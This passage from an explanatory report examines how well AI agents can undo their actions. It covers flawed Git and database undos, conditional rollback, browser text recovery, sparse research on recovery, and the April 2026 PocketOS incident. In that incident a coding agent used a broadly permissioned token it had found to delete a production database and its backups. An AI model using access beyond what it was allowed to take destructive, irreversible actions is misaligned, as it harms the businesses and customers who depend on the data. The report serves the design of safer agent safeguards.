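Similar problems occurred with Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. After the agent saved a version and a colleague saved another, the usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table met the planning definition of a successful undo, because it returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but it also erased the other person's row.

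A safer undo first checks whether the value has changed since the agent set it. If the agent changed a price from €10 to €20, the undo can be "set the price to €10 only if it is still €20". In the researchers' tests, this kind of check preserved later changes to the same value. The researchers made those changes one at a time, before the undo began, so the tests don't cover edits made during an undo.

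Some recovery methods work only with certain software. In one test, researchers typed text into a simple web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, restored the unsaved text, but Safari did not. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text from a more complex editor. A designer who wants to rely on an undo therefore has to test it with the software the agent will use.

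Few researchers report tests of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 covered retrieving information, but only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the information had been corrupted, or what resources it required. The counts are estimates, and rollback's share of the whole field may be even smaller because the researchers searched specifically for work on it.

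### The deleted PocketOS database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also wiped the backups, all within nine seconds. According to Particle News, the agent had found an access token with very broad permissions, then made one call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, which didn't require confirmation.

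PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old backup, and reservations and customer signups were missing. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the company later restored it, apparently in full. Particle News attributes the recovery to off-site backups that Railway kept for disasters.

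The recent backups were useless because the same call could delete them along with the database, but it didn't reach the off-site copies, which survived. A planner that treated the ordinary backups as independent of the database would have wrongly classed the deletion as reversible. The deletion turned out to be R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, because recovery was possible but only Railway could carry it out. A full restore still could not undo the outage.

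Railway has since added confirmation and recovery safeguards, including wider use of a policy that delays deletion by 48 hours. During the delay, a customer can cancel a mistaken deletion. This protects the data only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent's token can't be used to skip the delay.
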